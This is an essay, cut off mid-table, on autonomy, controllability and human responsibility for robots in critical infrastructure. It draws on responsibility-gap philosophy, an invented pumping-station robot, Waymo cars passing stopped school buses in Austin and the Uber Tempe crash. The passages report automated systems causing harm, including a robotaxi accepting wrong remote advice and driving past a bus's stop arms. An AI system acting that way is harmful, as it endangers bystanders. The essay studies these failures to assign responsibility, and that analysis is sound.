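# Autonomy, Controllability and Human Responsibility for Robots in Physical Infrastructure

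## Robots in infrastructure and the three terms at issue

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle, drone or ship. A legged robot that walks to a valve and closes it is embodied AI, while a program that advises an engineer to close the valve is ordinary software. Most of the engineering is older than the name. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, treat the field as an outgrowth of traditional robotics and call the term partly a marketing technique. The kind of decision the software makes is newer. Older automation follows a fixed sequence in a structured setting, whereas embodied AI must judge a situation in places that nobody arranged for it, according to *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a panel of engineers at the SAE World Congress.

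Critical infrastructure means the physical or virtual assets and systems on which a society's vital functions depend, including health, safety, security and economic well-being. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes this definition from European Union law and lists the eleven sectors that a 2022 EU directive covers: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Banking, finance and public administration use few robots, mostly to patrol buildings. In the other eight sectors, robots matter more each year, and a robot's mistake can injure a bystander or cut off a town's water.

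When that happens, people want to know how much the machine was deciding for itself (autonomy), whether anyone could have stopped it (controllability), and who has to answer for the result (responsibility).

### Robots already at work

The largest known purchase is in China. State Grid, which runs the power network in 26 of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (US$1 billion), according to *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* (Yang, 2026). *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* (Li, 2026), from Jiemian, the news outlet that broke the story, lists 5,000 four-legged robots to inspect substations and lines, 3,000 two-armed robots to handle equipment and respond to faults, and 500 humanoids to work on live lines. The budget works out to 300,000 yuan for each four-legged robot, the same as the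 article's figure for the yearly cost of one human inspector.

These are purchasing plans, and actual use lags behind them. *机器人投入电力现场* (林, 2026), a November 2026 report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes industry insiders who say the sector is still running small trials and is several years away from use at scale. At a recent competition for grid robots, many teams failed to get an equipment cabinet door open. Robots can walk around a substation and photograph it much more easily than they can handle the equipment in it.

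Robotaxis are further along. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), the fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and the company reportedly wants five times as many within 14 months.

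Energy companies have begun to use NOMAD drones, which land on live high-voltage lines to recharge and then fly on without returning to a base. *Energy companies deploy drones that can recharge by straddling power lines* (Tyson, 2026) reports that the drones have logged over 20,000 hours and that each has 25 km of grid to monitor. At sea, uncrewed vessels already inspect pipelines and cables. For example, the 24-metre Reach Remote 1 maps and inspects the seabed with nobody aboard. *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) cites a count of 825 commercial designs and prototypes for uncrewed vessels from more than 300 suppliers. Cargo shipping has been slower to follow. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness) reports that the electric ship Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board in July 2026 while it waited for final approval.

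Robots need to be more reliable when they are used at scale. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these mistakes would presumably be harmless, such as a foot put down twice or a photograph out of focus. But a fleet of several thousand robots would make hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day, and some would involve a switch or a valve.

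### An invented robot

Rules for such machines are easier to judge against a specific case. The following case is invented and is not based on any real product or company.

A four-legged robot inspects a water pumping station by reading gauges and looking for leaks, and it can turn valves with an arm on its back. It walks at 1.2 metres per second, an ordinary human pace, so it travels another 1.2 metres for every second a stop command takes to reach it. A supervisor, the person who watches or assists robots during operation, looks after eight of these robots from a control room some distance away. If the supervisor divided an hour equally among them, each would get seven and a half minutes.

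Four firms are involved in the robot's work. A water company owns the station and is also the operating company, meaning that it runs the robots and employs the supervisor. A second firm built the robot, and a third supplied the AI model that interprets the camera images and chooses the next action. The fourth, the integrator, connected the model to the robot and the robot to the station's systems, and configured everything for this site.

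### Autonomy, controllability and five kinds of responsibility

From here on, autonomy means the set of decisions a machine makes and carries out without a person's approval, under stated conditions. Because autonomy is a set of decisions, an inspector learns very little from a single figure for how autonomous a robot is. The pumping-station robot may choose its own path around a puddle but need permission to operate any valve. If a software update lets it close one particular valve without permission, its autonomy has grown, even if its walking and vision haven't changed.

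Controllability is the property of a system that lets a person or other outside agent intervene in its functioning. It can vary independently of autonomy. A robot that makes nearly all its own decisions is still highly controllable if its supervisor can stop it at any moment and it stays stopped. Losing the radio link inside a pipe makes a remote-controlled crawler uncontrollable, even though it decides nothing for itself.

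Responsibility is harder to define, because the everyday word covers at least five different things. Suppose one night the robot mistakes condensation on the floor for a leak and closes a valve to isolate the line while a pump is running. The pressure surges, an old joint bursts, and the jet of water knocks over a technician, who breaks a wrist. The supervisor is busy with another of the eight robots, which has fallen on a staircase.

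The robot and the corrosion in the joint are both responsible in the sense that they caused the burst. Being responsible in this sense requires no mind or duty, as when people say that frost was responsible for a cracked pipe.

Responsibility can also mean a role with duties, which somebody holds whether or not anything goes wrong. The supervisor was responsible for the eight robots that night, and the integrator had been responsible, months earlier, for deciding which valves the robot could reach through its software.

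Whether someone deserves blame is a separate question, because people ordinarily blame someone who knew or should have known what was about to happen and could have acted otherwise. The supervisor was attending to a fallen robot, as the job required, and had no warning about the valve, so blaming the supervisor seems unfair. It is possible that nobody at the four firms did anything seriously wrong.

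Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone entitled to ask. The water company owes this duty to the injured technician, the safety regulator and the customers left without water, whether or not it deserves blame.

Liability, finally, is the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it. Depending on the country and the facts, it might fall on the water company as employer or on the robot's maker for a defective product, and many legal systems impose some liability without proof of fault. The insurer that ends up paying did not cause the harm or help run the station.

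So "who was responsible?" has several true answers for the same night. The robot was responsible as a cause, the supervisor by role, the water company for giving an account, and whichever firm a court picks for compensation. Perhaps nobody was to blame. Arguments about robots often go wrong when one speaker means blame and the other means compensation. Perlo and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a highly autonomous robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ, and they treat whom to blame and how to collect damages as separate questions.

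### The case for bounding autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, bring the three terms together in an argument about crises that starts from how engineers build AI systems. Training data and probability models prepare a system for uncertainty that resembles the past, such as the normal spread of gauge readings or the usual ways a pump wears out. A system can handle such uncertainty very well and still have no basis for handling a situation that its data never represented.

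They add that infrastructure regularly produces such situations. Some risks are of a kind nobody has imagined. In some crises, cause and effect become clear only afterwards, and a few crises remain unintelligible even in hindsight. Networks also depend on one another, and failures in electricity and telecommunications spread to other networks, so a small fault can have effects far from where it began. An AI system that meets conditions for which it has no adequate rule may do nothing, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat its last response or behave erratically. In a tightly connected network, any of these responses can cause failures elsewhere.

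They conclude that autonomy in infrastructure must be bounded, with people keeping authority over high-consequence decisions. They describe four oversight modes, ranging from no human in the decision to a human who sets the goals and limits. They do not demand that people approve everything, and they accept full automation where humans are physically too slow, as in balancing an electrical load within milliseconds. They grant that people do badly in crises, when stress narrows attention and information overload and bias degrade judgement.

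If both machines and people falter when something truly new happens, as the paper concedes, the case for human authority depends on people faltering less, or in ways that are easier to recover from. Sharma and Pursiainen cite research on organisations to credit people with better contextual interpretation and moral judgement and a talent for improvising, but they report no test that compares human operators with an AI system in the same unfamiliar emergency. The premise about AI also concerns abilities that are changing. Rachman and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models now run robots with surprising ability, though they add that versatile robots remain unreliable. A better model would narrow the range of situations that count as unfamiliar, but it would not obviously remove them, since part of the argument concerns the crises themselves and holds whatever software is in use.

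Liang Shouyu, a senior technical expert at China Southern Power Grid, the country's other main grid operator, raised a more practical objection. He told 林 that once hundreds or thousands of robots are running, people cannot back them up remotely. On that view, the robots must be able to solve problems alone almost as well as a human could, especially at remote substations with no staff. Sharma and Pursiainen want humans kept in reserve for such problems, but Liang expects them to arise too often, and in too many places, for humans to handle. Both views may be right. If a fleet is too large for people to supervise and its robots are not capable enough to work unsupervised, the remedy is a smaller fleet or a shorter list of permitted actions.

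Another reason for bounds is that, according to Sharma and Pursiainen, delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. They do not say which of the five senses of responsibility they mean, and the blurring probably differs in each.

### What "operational" asks for

Sharma and Pursiainen write that the relation between autonomy, controllability and human responsibility must be "specified in operational terms" for robots that work directly on infrastructure. They do not provide this specification, but their closest attempt is a condition drawn from two ISO documents that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over control in time. They also match oversight modes to types of infrastructure. For water systems, they recommend supervision during routine inspection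 and human approval for interventions that affect safety or continuity of service.

The advice is sensible, but the pumping station's manager could not yet act on it. It gives no figure for "in time", and the manager needs one for a robot that moves at 1.2 metres per second. The paper also does not specify whether the water company, the integrator or a regulator must decide which of the station's valves affect continuity of service, or who is responsible for a decision that the robot made by itself.

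A requirement is operational when two inspectors, separately applying the same document to the same robot, would reach the same verdict. The document must therefore specify what to do, under which conditions, what to measure and which result is a pass. "The supervisor exercises effective oversight" is not operational, because one inspector could be satisfied by eight live video feeds on the supervisor's desk while another could conclude that nobody could follow them all.

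A requirement can instead specify a test whose result two inspectors can agree on. With all eight robots running, an inspector orders one of them to a valve on the restricted list twenty times over a shift, without warning the supervisor. Each time, the robot must stop before touching the valve and stay stopped until the supervisor on duty approves. The same approach works for responsibility in the sense of a role. An inspector picks fifty minutes at random from the past month and checks whether the station's log names one supervisor on duty for each minute. It does not work for blame, because two careful inspectors with the same log could still disagree about whether the supervisor deserved any.

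## Why responsibility for a robot's action is hard to assign

Some philosophers think that certain machines may cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. They call this a responsibility gap, where harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term, and much of the later debate responds to its argument.

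### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The maker's manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. Responsibility rests with whoever had control, so a person who burns down a house with a candle that burned normally is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle exploded.

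Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident, even when the machine cannot learn. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society bears the loss. He then supposes that the vehicle can learn. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. This vehicle also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on records it had collected on Mars.

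The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that such mistakes were possible. The commanding officer deployed the weapon, but the more autonomous it is, the less that order determines whom it attacks. Punishing the weapon would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

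The shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack that control and foresight over some of its actions.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore some harms leave nobody to blame.

Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

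### How well the premises hold

The requirement of control and foresight is plausible, but it does not specify when a person must have had them. A driver who sets off with failing brakes has no control when the car hits someone, but people still blame the driver for setting off. Matthias allows something similar in a footnote, granting that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warning of its dangers. In the pumping-station accident, the supervisor had no control when the robot closed the valve, but months earlier the integrator had complete control over which valves the robot's software could reach.

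The requirement also applies to blame, not to every kind of responsibility. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. But liability does not always depend on fault. Even if the argument succeeds, the injured technician may have nobody to blame and still receive compensation.

Whether makers and users lack foresight depends on how precisely they must foresee the harm. Anyone who had tested the robot's vision could have predicted that it would sometimes mistake harmless water for a leak and eventually close a valve needlessly, even though nobody could have predicted that it would misread that patch of condensation on that night. Matthias points out that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so he regards them as a feature of the design and not simply a defect. This weakens his own case, because a firm that knows errors will happen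 can limit the damage they do. The claim that makers and users lack foresight holds better for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to imagine, which Sharma and Pursiainen expect to keep occurring in infrastructure.

Matthias's examples also depend on machines that change after they leave the maker. The makers of many robots instead train a model, test it and leave it unchanged until the next release. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it checks with every software release whether its cars still refuse unsafe suggestions from remote staff. Such a company controls which version is on the road. It may still be unable to predict what that version will do because, as Matthias explains, engineers can test a neural network's behaviour but cannot look up what it has learned or missed.

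Many people blame robots, although few dispute that a robot cannot deserve blame. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, cite research in which people held robots responsible for failed interactions because they thought the robots had human-like minds. Cheng and Zhang warn that blaming the robot takes pressure off the people and institutions behind it.

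Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if makers, users and machines are the only candidates for blame. If "makers and users" means individuals, the argument leaves out organisations. A company that has received nineteen complaints about a fault knows about the danger, even if the employee on duty does not. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve blame in the way a person can, but if it knew about the danger, "nobody could have foreseen this" is at least a poor excuse.

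### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of several problems. They call his the culpability gap, in which people contribute to a harm but each has a legitimate excuse. They think this gap predates learning machines, because bureaucracies and companies have long produced the same result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds participants and makes the system harder to understand. If people can routinely escape blame, they have less reason to take care, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. With no legitimate target for their anger, people may also blame a scapegoat.

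A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own actions to one another because those actions depend on an opaque system. The paper's example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. At the pumping station, the supervisor could not tell the injured technician why the robot closed the valve. The gap can also arise between engineers at the model supplier and those at the integrator, who may never have discussed how sure the robot should be of a leak before it isolates a line.

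The public accountability gap arises when a public body cannot give citizens the explanation it owes them. When an agency relies on AI, some of its discretion passes to technical specialists, often in private companies whose work is harder for the public to examine. A publicly owned water company might be unable to explain an outage because its supplier treats the robot's decision process as a trade secret.

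Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap in it appears when the people who design, manage or use a system don't recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. This happens when a manager considers only a robot's technical benefits, or when a conscientious supervisor has no time to watch the eight robots assigned to them.

A remedy for one gap can leave another open. A detailed log may show why the robot closed the valve, but it does not make anyone blameworthy, and an insurer may pay the technician without explaining what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that any single technical or legal fix is enough. They favour meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands their own role.

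### Replies to the argument

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that autonomous machines create a gap in responsibility. He describes responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as demanding explanations and imposing consequences, which people have always adapted to new cases. They can demand answers from a robot's developers, and they can correct or restrict the robot. This argument is persuasive about accountability, which does not depend on fault, but less so about blame, because taking a robot out of service fixes a problem without establishing whether anyone wronged a technician harmed by the robot.

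John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are worth having. His argument concerns choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for a loss that no decision could have avoided, and handing the choice to a machine might spare people that burden. Infrastructure operators can face such choices too, for example when a grid operator has to black out one district to save the rest. But the valve at the pumping station was not a tragic choice, because the robot could have left it open and hurt nobody. Most robot accidents probably had a harmless alternative too.

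Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about medical AI, argue that the people and institutions involved should voluntarily accept some moral responsibility for outcomes they are not to blame for. A water company could likewise promise, before its first robot arrives, to answer for everything its robots do, so that the public would know whom to ask. But a company can easily make such a promise and then regret it after an expensive accident, so there must be some way to enforce it.

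On a more practical view, someone is usually at fault, perhaps several people to a small degree, but outsiders cannot work out who did what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that modern work divides tasks among people and technical components that affect one another, and that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems. Cheng and Zhang borrow the phrase "many things" for the technical side of this problem, alongside "many hands" for the human side.

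If investigators had every log and email, and every witness told the truth, they could close the kind of responsibility gap that the practical view attributes to missing evidence. They still couldn't close a gap of Matthias's kind, because nobody would have had enough control and foresight to be held responsible. A recent case in Texas shows which kind of gap is more important in practice.

### A school bus in Austin

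At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching from the opposite direction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what followed in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

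The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance service. Another car drove past. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

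Waymo already knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses. On 24 November 2025, an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, emailed the company about a letter from the Austin school district. In the email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the official mentioned 19 documented incidents and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. In one incident, according to the district's letter as reported by NPR (2025), a car passed while a student was still in the road. Waymo refused to stop driving at those times (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). It had finished a software update on 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

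| Party | Contribution | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Remote agent | Gave the wrong answer | Whatever the car's cameras showed, which the NTSB has not described |
| Waymo, as developer | Designed software that drove on after the wrong answer | That its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then continued, which was the reason for the recall |
| Waymo, as operating company | Kept its cars running at school times | That the district had documented at least 19 violations |
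| NHTSA | Opened an inquiry in October 2025 and asked Waymo about a halt | Much the same as Waymo about the violations, but less about the software |
| School district | Reported the violations and asked for a halt | What its buses' cameras recorded, but not why the cars drove on |
| Five other drivers | Passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did | That the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out |

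The agent is the easiest party to blame, but their responsibility is the hardest to judge. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes exchanges that typically last seconds, and the company measures agents on how quickly and correctly they handle requests. An agent who answered carelessly despite a clear view of the flashing lights deserves some blame, but one who had only a few seconds to look at a poor image deserves much less. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres, which would hardly matter for a stationary bus.

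A more serious difficulty with blaming the agent alone is that the agent's mistake may not fully explain why the car drove on. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that remote staff only give advice, which the car's software can use or reject. The software had a view of the same bus, and Waymo had designed it to accept the answer. Markey's office also noted that all seven companies it questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that this car did not.

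Waymo's chief safety officer told a local television station that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do (Education Week, 2026). Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He points to rough calculations that put Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling the dispute would require a count of the stopped buses the cars had met, and "thousands" of encounters is too vague. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its cars' operating limits until it had fixed the fault.

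The Austin case is therefore poor evidence for the responsibility gap Matthias describes. The company could not have predicted this particular wrong answer, but it had ample warning that its cars might pass a stopped bus. The public lacks the information needed to assign responsibility. It does not know what the agent saw or why the software accepted the answer, and none of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without the cameras on Austin's buses, the incident might never have come to light. In Atlanta, Koopman notes, reports depended on people who happened to see a violation.

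As of early December 2026, the NTSB has not published a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update worked, since most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

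### Blame and the nearest human

Two days after the NTSB released its preliminary account, a trade magazine covered it under the inaccurate headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The NTSB had not made that determination, and according to the article itself, the investigation was still open.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both emphasised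 the operators' mistakes, although the automation had left the operators confused about what was happening. A few case histories can show how this happens, but not how often. An operator's mistake comes last and is easy to describe, while a design decision may have been made years earlier by a whole department.

The best-known test of the idea for self-driving cars is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator employed to take over when necessary, was behind the wheel.

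According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each switch discarded the history of her movement, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent needless braking at false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez braked after the car had hit Herzberg.

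The NTSB named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had not assessed safety risks adequately, had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about the complacency that develops when people monitor a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

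In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez, however, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's account. It was reasonable to blame Vasquez, because she had a clear duty to watch the road and an attentive driver might well have stopped in time. But it was unreasonable to blame her alone, because Uber had made her attention the main protection against a known weakness in its software and then did little to make sure she was paying attention.

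Remote staff are even more exposed to this kind of blame than Vasquez was, because they have less control. Waymo says in its letter that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. This is a sensible way to correct an agent, but it doesn't fix a badly worded question or a poor camera image. Similarly, a report that gave the cause of the pumping-station accident as "supervisor failed to intervene" would be accurate, but it would not address the robot's access to the valve.

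### What infrastructure adds

Waymo develops the driving software, runs the fleet and manages the remote assistance service, so it holds most of the evidence about the Austin incident. The evidence from the pumping station is split among four firms. The model supplier can examine how the model interprets an image of condensation, but only the integrator knows why the software had access to the valve. The water company has the supervisor's records and the pressure readings. Each firm has a reason to show that another firm made the decisive mistake, and none can reconstruct the whole night from its own records.

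Infrastructure failures also spread. On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and its operators did not realise their network was in trouble. Several power lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. The failure spread across the region and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout faulted both FirstEnergy and the regional body that should have helped it see the danger.

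No robot was involved, but a robot could start a similar chain of events, and Matthias's argument is stronger in such a case. A water company can foresee that its robot will sometimes close the wrong valve. It may be unable to know that the resulting drop in pressure will shut down a data centre's cooling system, or that the data centre's backup is out of service that week. The company may deserve blame for closing the valve but not for everything that followed, and the organisations further along the chain may not have known that the robot existed.

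The people harmed by a robot often had no say in its use. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, the people waiting for the ambulance had not chosen to use a robotaxi, as a passenger does. A police officer had to get into the car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Most water customers have no choice either, since they cannot change supplier. A household that loses its water because of the robot has no contract with the robot's maker, the model supplier or the integrator, and probably no right to see their records.

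## Setting limits on what a robot may decide

The pumping-station robot was able to close the wrong valve because somebody had allowed it to close valves. The water company could have set limits by choosing a robot with a certain level of autonomy, or by listing the robot's possible actions and deciding which it could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Most discussions start with levels of autonomy, which engineers have used for almost fifty years.

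### Scales of autonomy

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the most influential scale of automation, which they devised for remote-controlled undersea robots, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At the first of its ten levels, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, first a full set, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

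A robot's job usually involves several kinds of work, which may have different levels of autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The pumping-station robot could read gauges and diagnose leaks without help, recommend closing a valve but wait for approval, and then turn the valve itself. Averaging its levels of autonomy across the four functions would hide the need for that approval.

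SAE, an international association of engineers, sets out the usual scale for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Up to Level 2, a driver must supervise continually. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an obvious fault. A Level 4 car needs no human driver to keep it safe under its defined conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a human could. Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026) places Waymo's cars at Level 4.

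That label is correct, but Austin's school district would have learned very little from it. The Waymo car was at Level 4 both when it stopped for the school bus and when it drove past the stop arms. The company's software update was supposed to change how its cars behaved around school buses, but it did not change their level. The levels also cover only the task of driving. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) explains that SAE's definition of that task leaves out strategic choices, which would include Waymo's decision to keep its cars running at school times. SAE warns that the taxonomy is not a safety standard. It defines each person's role by the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. In Tempe, Vasquez was doing something very different from what her role required.

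Levels are also a poor guide to how well people and automation will work together. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance. Process control is closer to running a pumping station than driving is.

### Eight scores instead of one

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, add that levels mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car relies on a human as its fallback, but on one maritime scale a Level 3 ship does not. A low level can also make a system look safer than it is, because the level doesn't reflect how unpredictable the software or the surroundings are.

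Their alternative gives a system eight scores, each from 0 to 5. Two design scores measure how loosely the designers specified its behaviour and how well it adapts to change. Two cover the range and complexity of its tasks, and two cover the variety of its surroundings and how fast they change. The last two measure the extent to which it can work without human intervention and without human monitoring. Each of the roughly 1.7 million possible combinations forms a shape on an eight-spoked chart.

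Porter and colleagues try the scheme on four versions of an imagined robot that inspects solar farms. The second version plans its own route between given points while an operator regularly checks its data. The third does the same work, but nobody watches in real time and an operator reviews the data after each mission. From the second version to the third, the score for independence from monitoring rises from 1 to 3, and the score for independence from intervention rises from 3 to 4. A company comparing the two can see that the third lacks live monitoring but is otherwise much the same.

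In the same example, the second version scores 2 for how loosely its designers specified it and the third scores 3, yet the written justifications for the two scores are identical. This may be a slip, but the scheme's evaluation would not have revealed it. Sixteen people answered a questionnaire about how easy and useful they found the scheme, but it did not test whether two of them would give the same robot the same scores.

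INSYTE is useful for comparing robots before buying one and for spotting bad combinations, such as rigid software in a place that changes quickly. But even if all eight scores were accurate, someone would still have to decide which valves a robot may turn.

### Operating limits

Operating limits are the places, conditions and tasks for which a robot is approved. They are useful only if somebody can check them, so a limit should read "at least 50 lux at the camera", which a light meter can measure, rather than "good lighting". The pumping-station robot, for example, might be approved to work only in the pump hall and two mapped corridors, with less than two centimetres of water on the floor, a working radio link and no maintenance crew within a marked area.

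The limits should also cover the robot's own condition. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on high-resolution simulated images that fails when the real camera has a lower resolution. A technician who replaces a broken camera with a cheaper, lower-resolution one could therefore take the robot outside its limits, even if its location doesn't change.

Some limits depend on conditions a robot can measure directly, such as light, temperature and the strength of its radio link, but its location is harder to measure. Many robots find their way by matching what they sense to landmarks they recorded earlier. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a wrong match can badly distort both the robot's map and its estimate of where it is. A robot confined to one of two identical corridors could therefore mistake one for the other, and its software would enforce the rule in the wrong place. A radio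 beacon or a coded marker at each door would give the robot a second source to check its location against.

The hardest conditions to handle are those nobody thought to list. Engineers can add a detector that compares new images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. But the detector can raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a newly painted wall, and miss a new condition when the image still resembles the training data. Engineers also can't rely on the model's confidence alone. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that were unrecognizable to people, and a leading network classified them as everyday objects with over 99% confidence.

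A robot that detects it is going outside its limits can stop work, call for help or move to a safe state. If it fails to detect this, it carries on as usual and its supervisor sees nothing wrong. The patch of condensation at the pumping station would not have triggered an alarm, because the lighting, location and depth of water were all within limits.

Sometimes a company knows its system's limits but doesn't build them into the system. In March 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing a road in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on there. The NTSB's list of causes included the driver's inattention and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

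### Four oversight modes

A robot may still need a person for some decisions even within its operating limits. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four oversight modes and suggest when to use each.

| Oversight mode | The person's part | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
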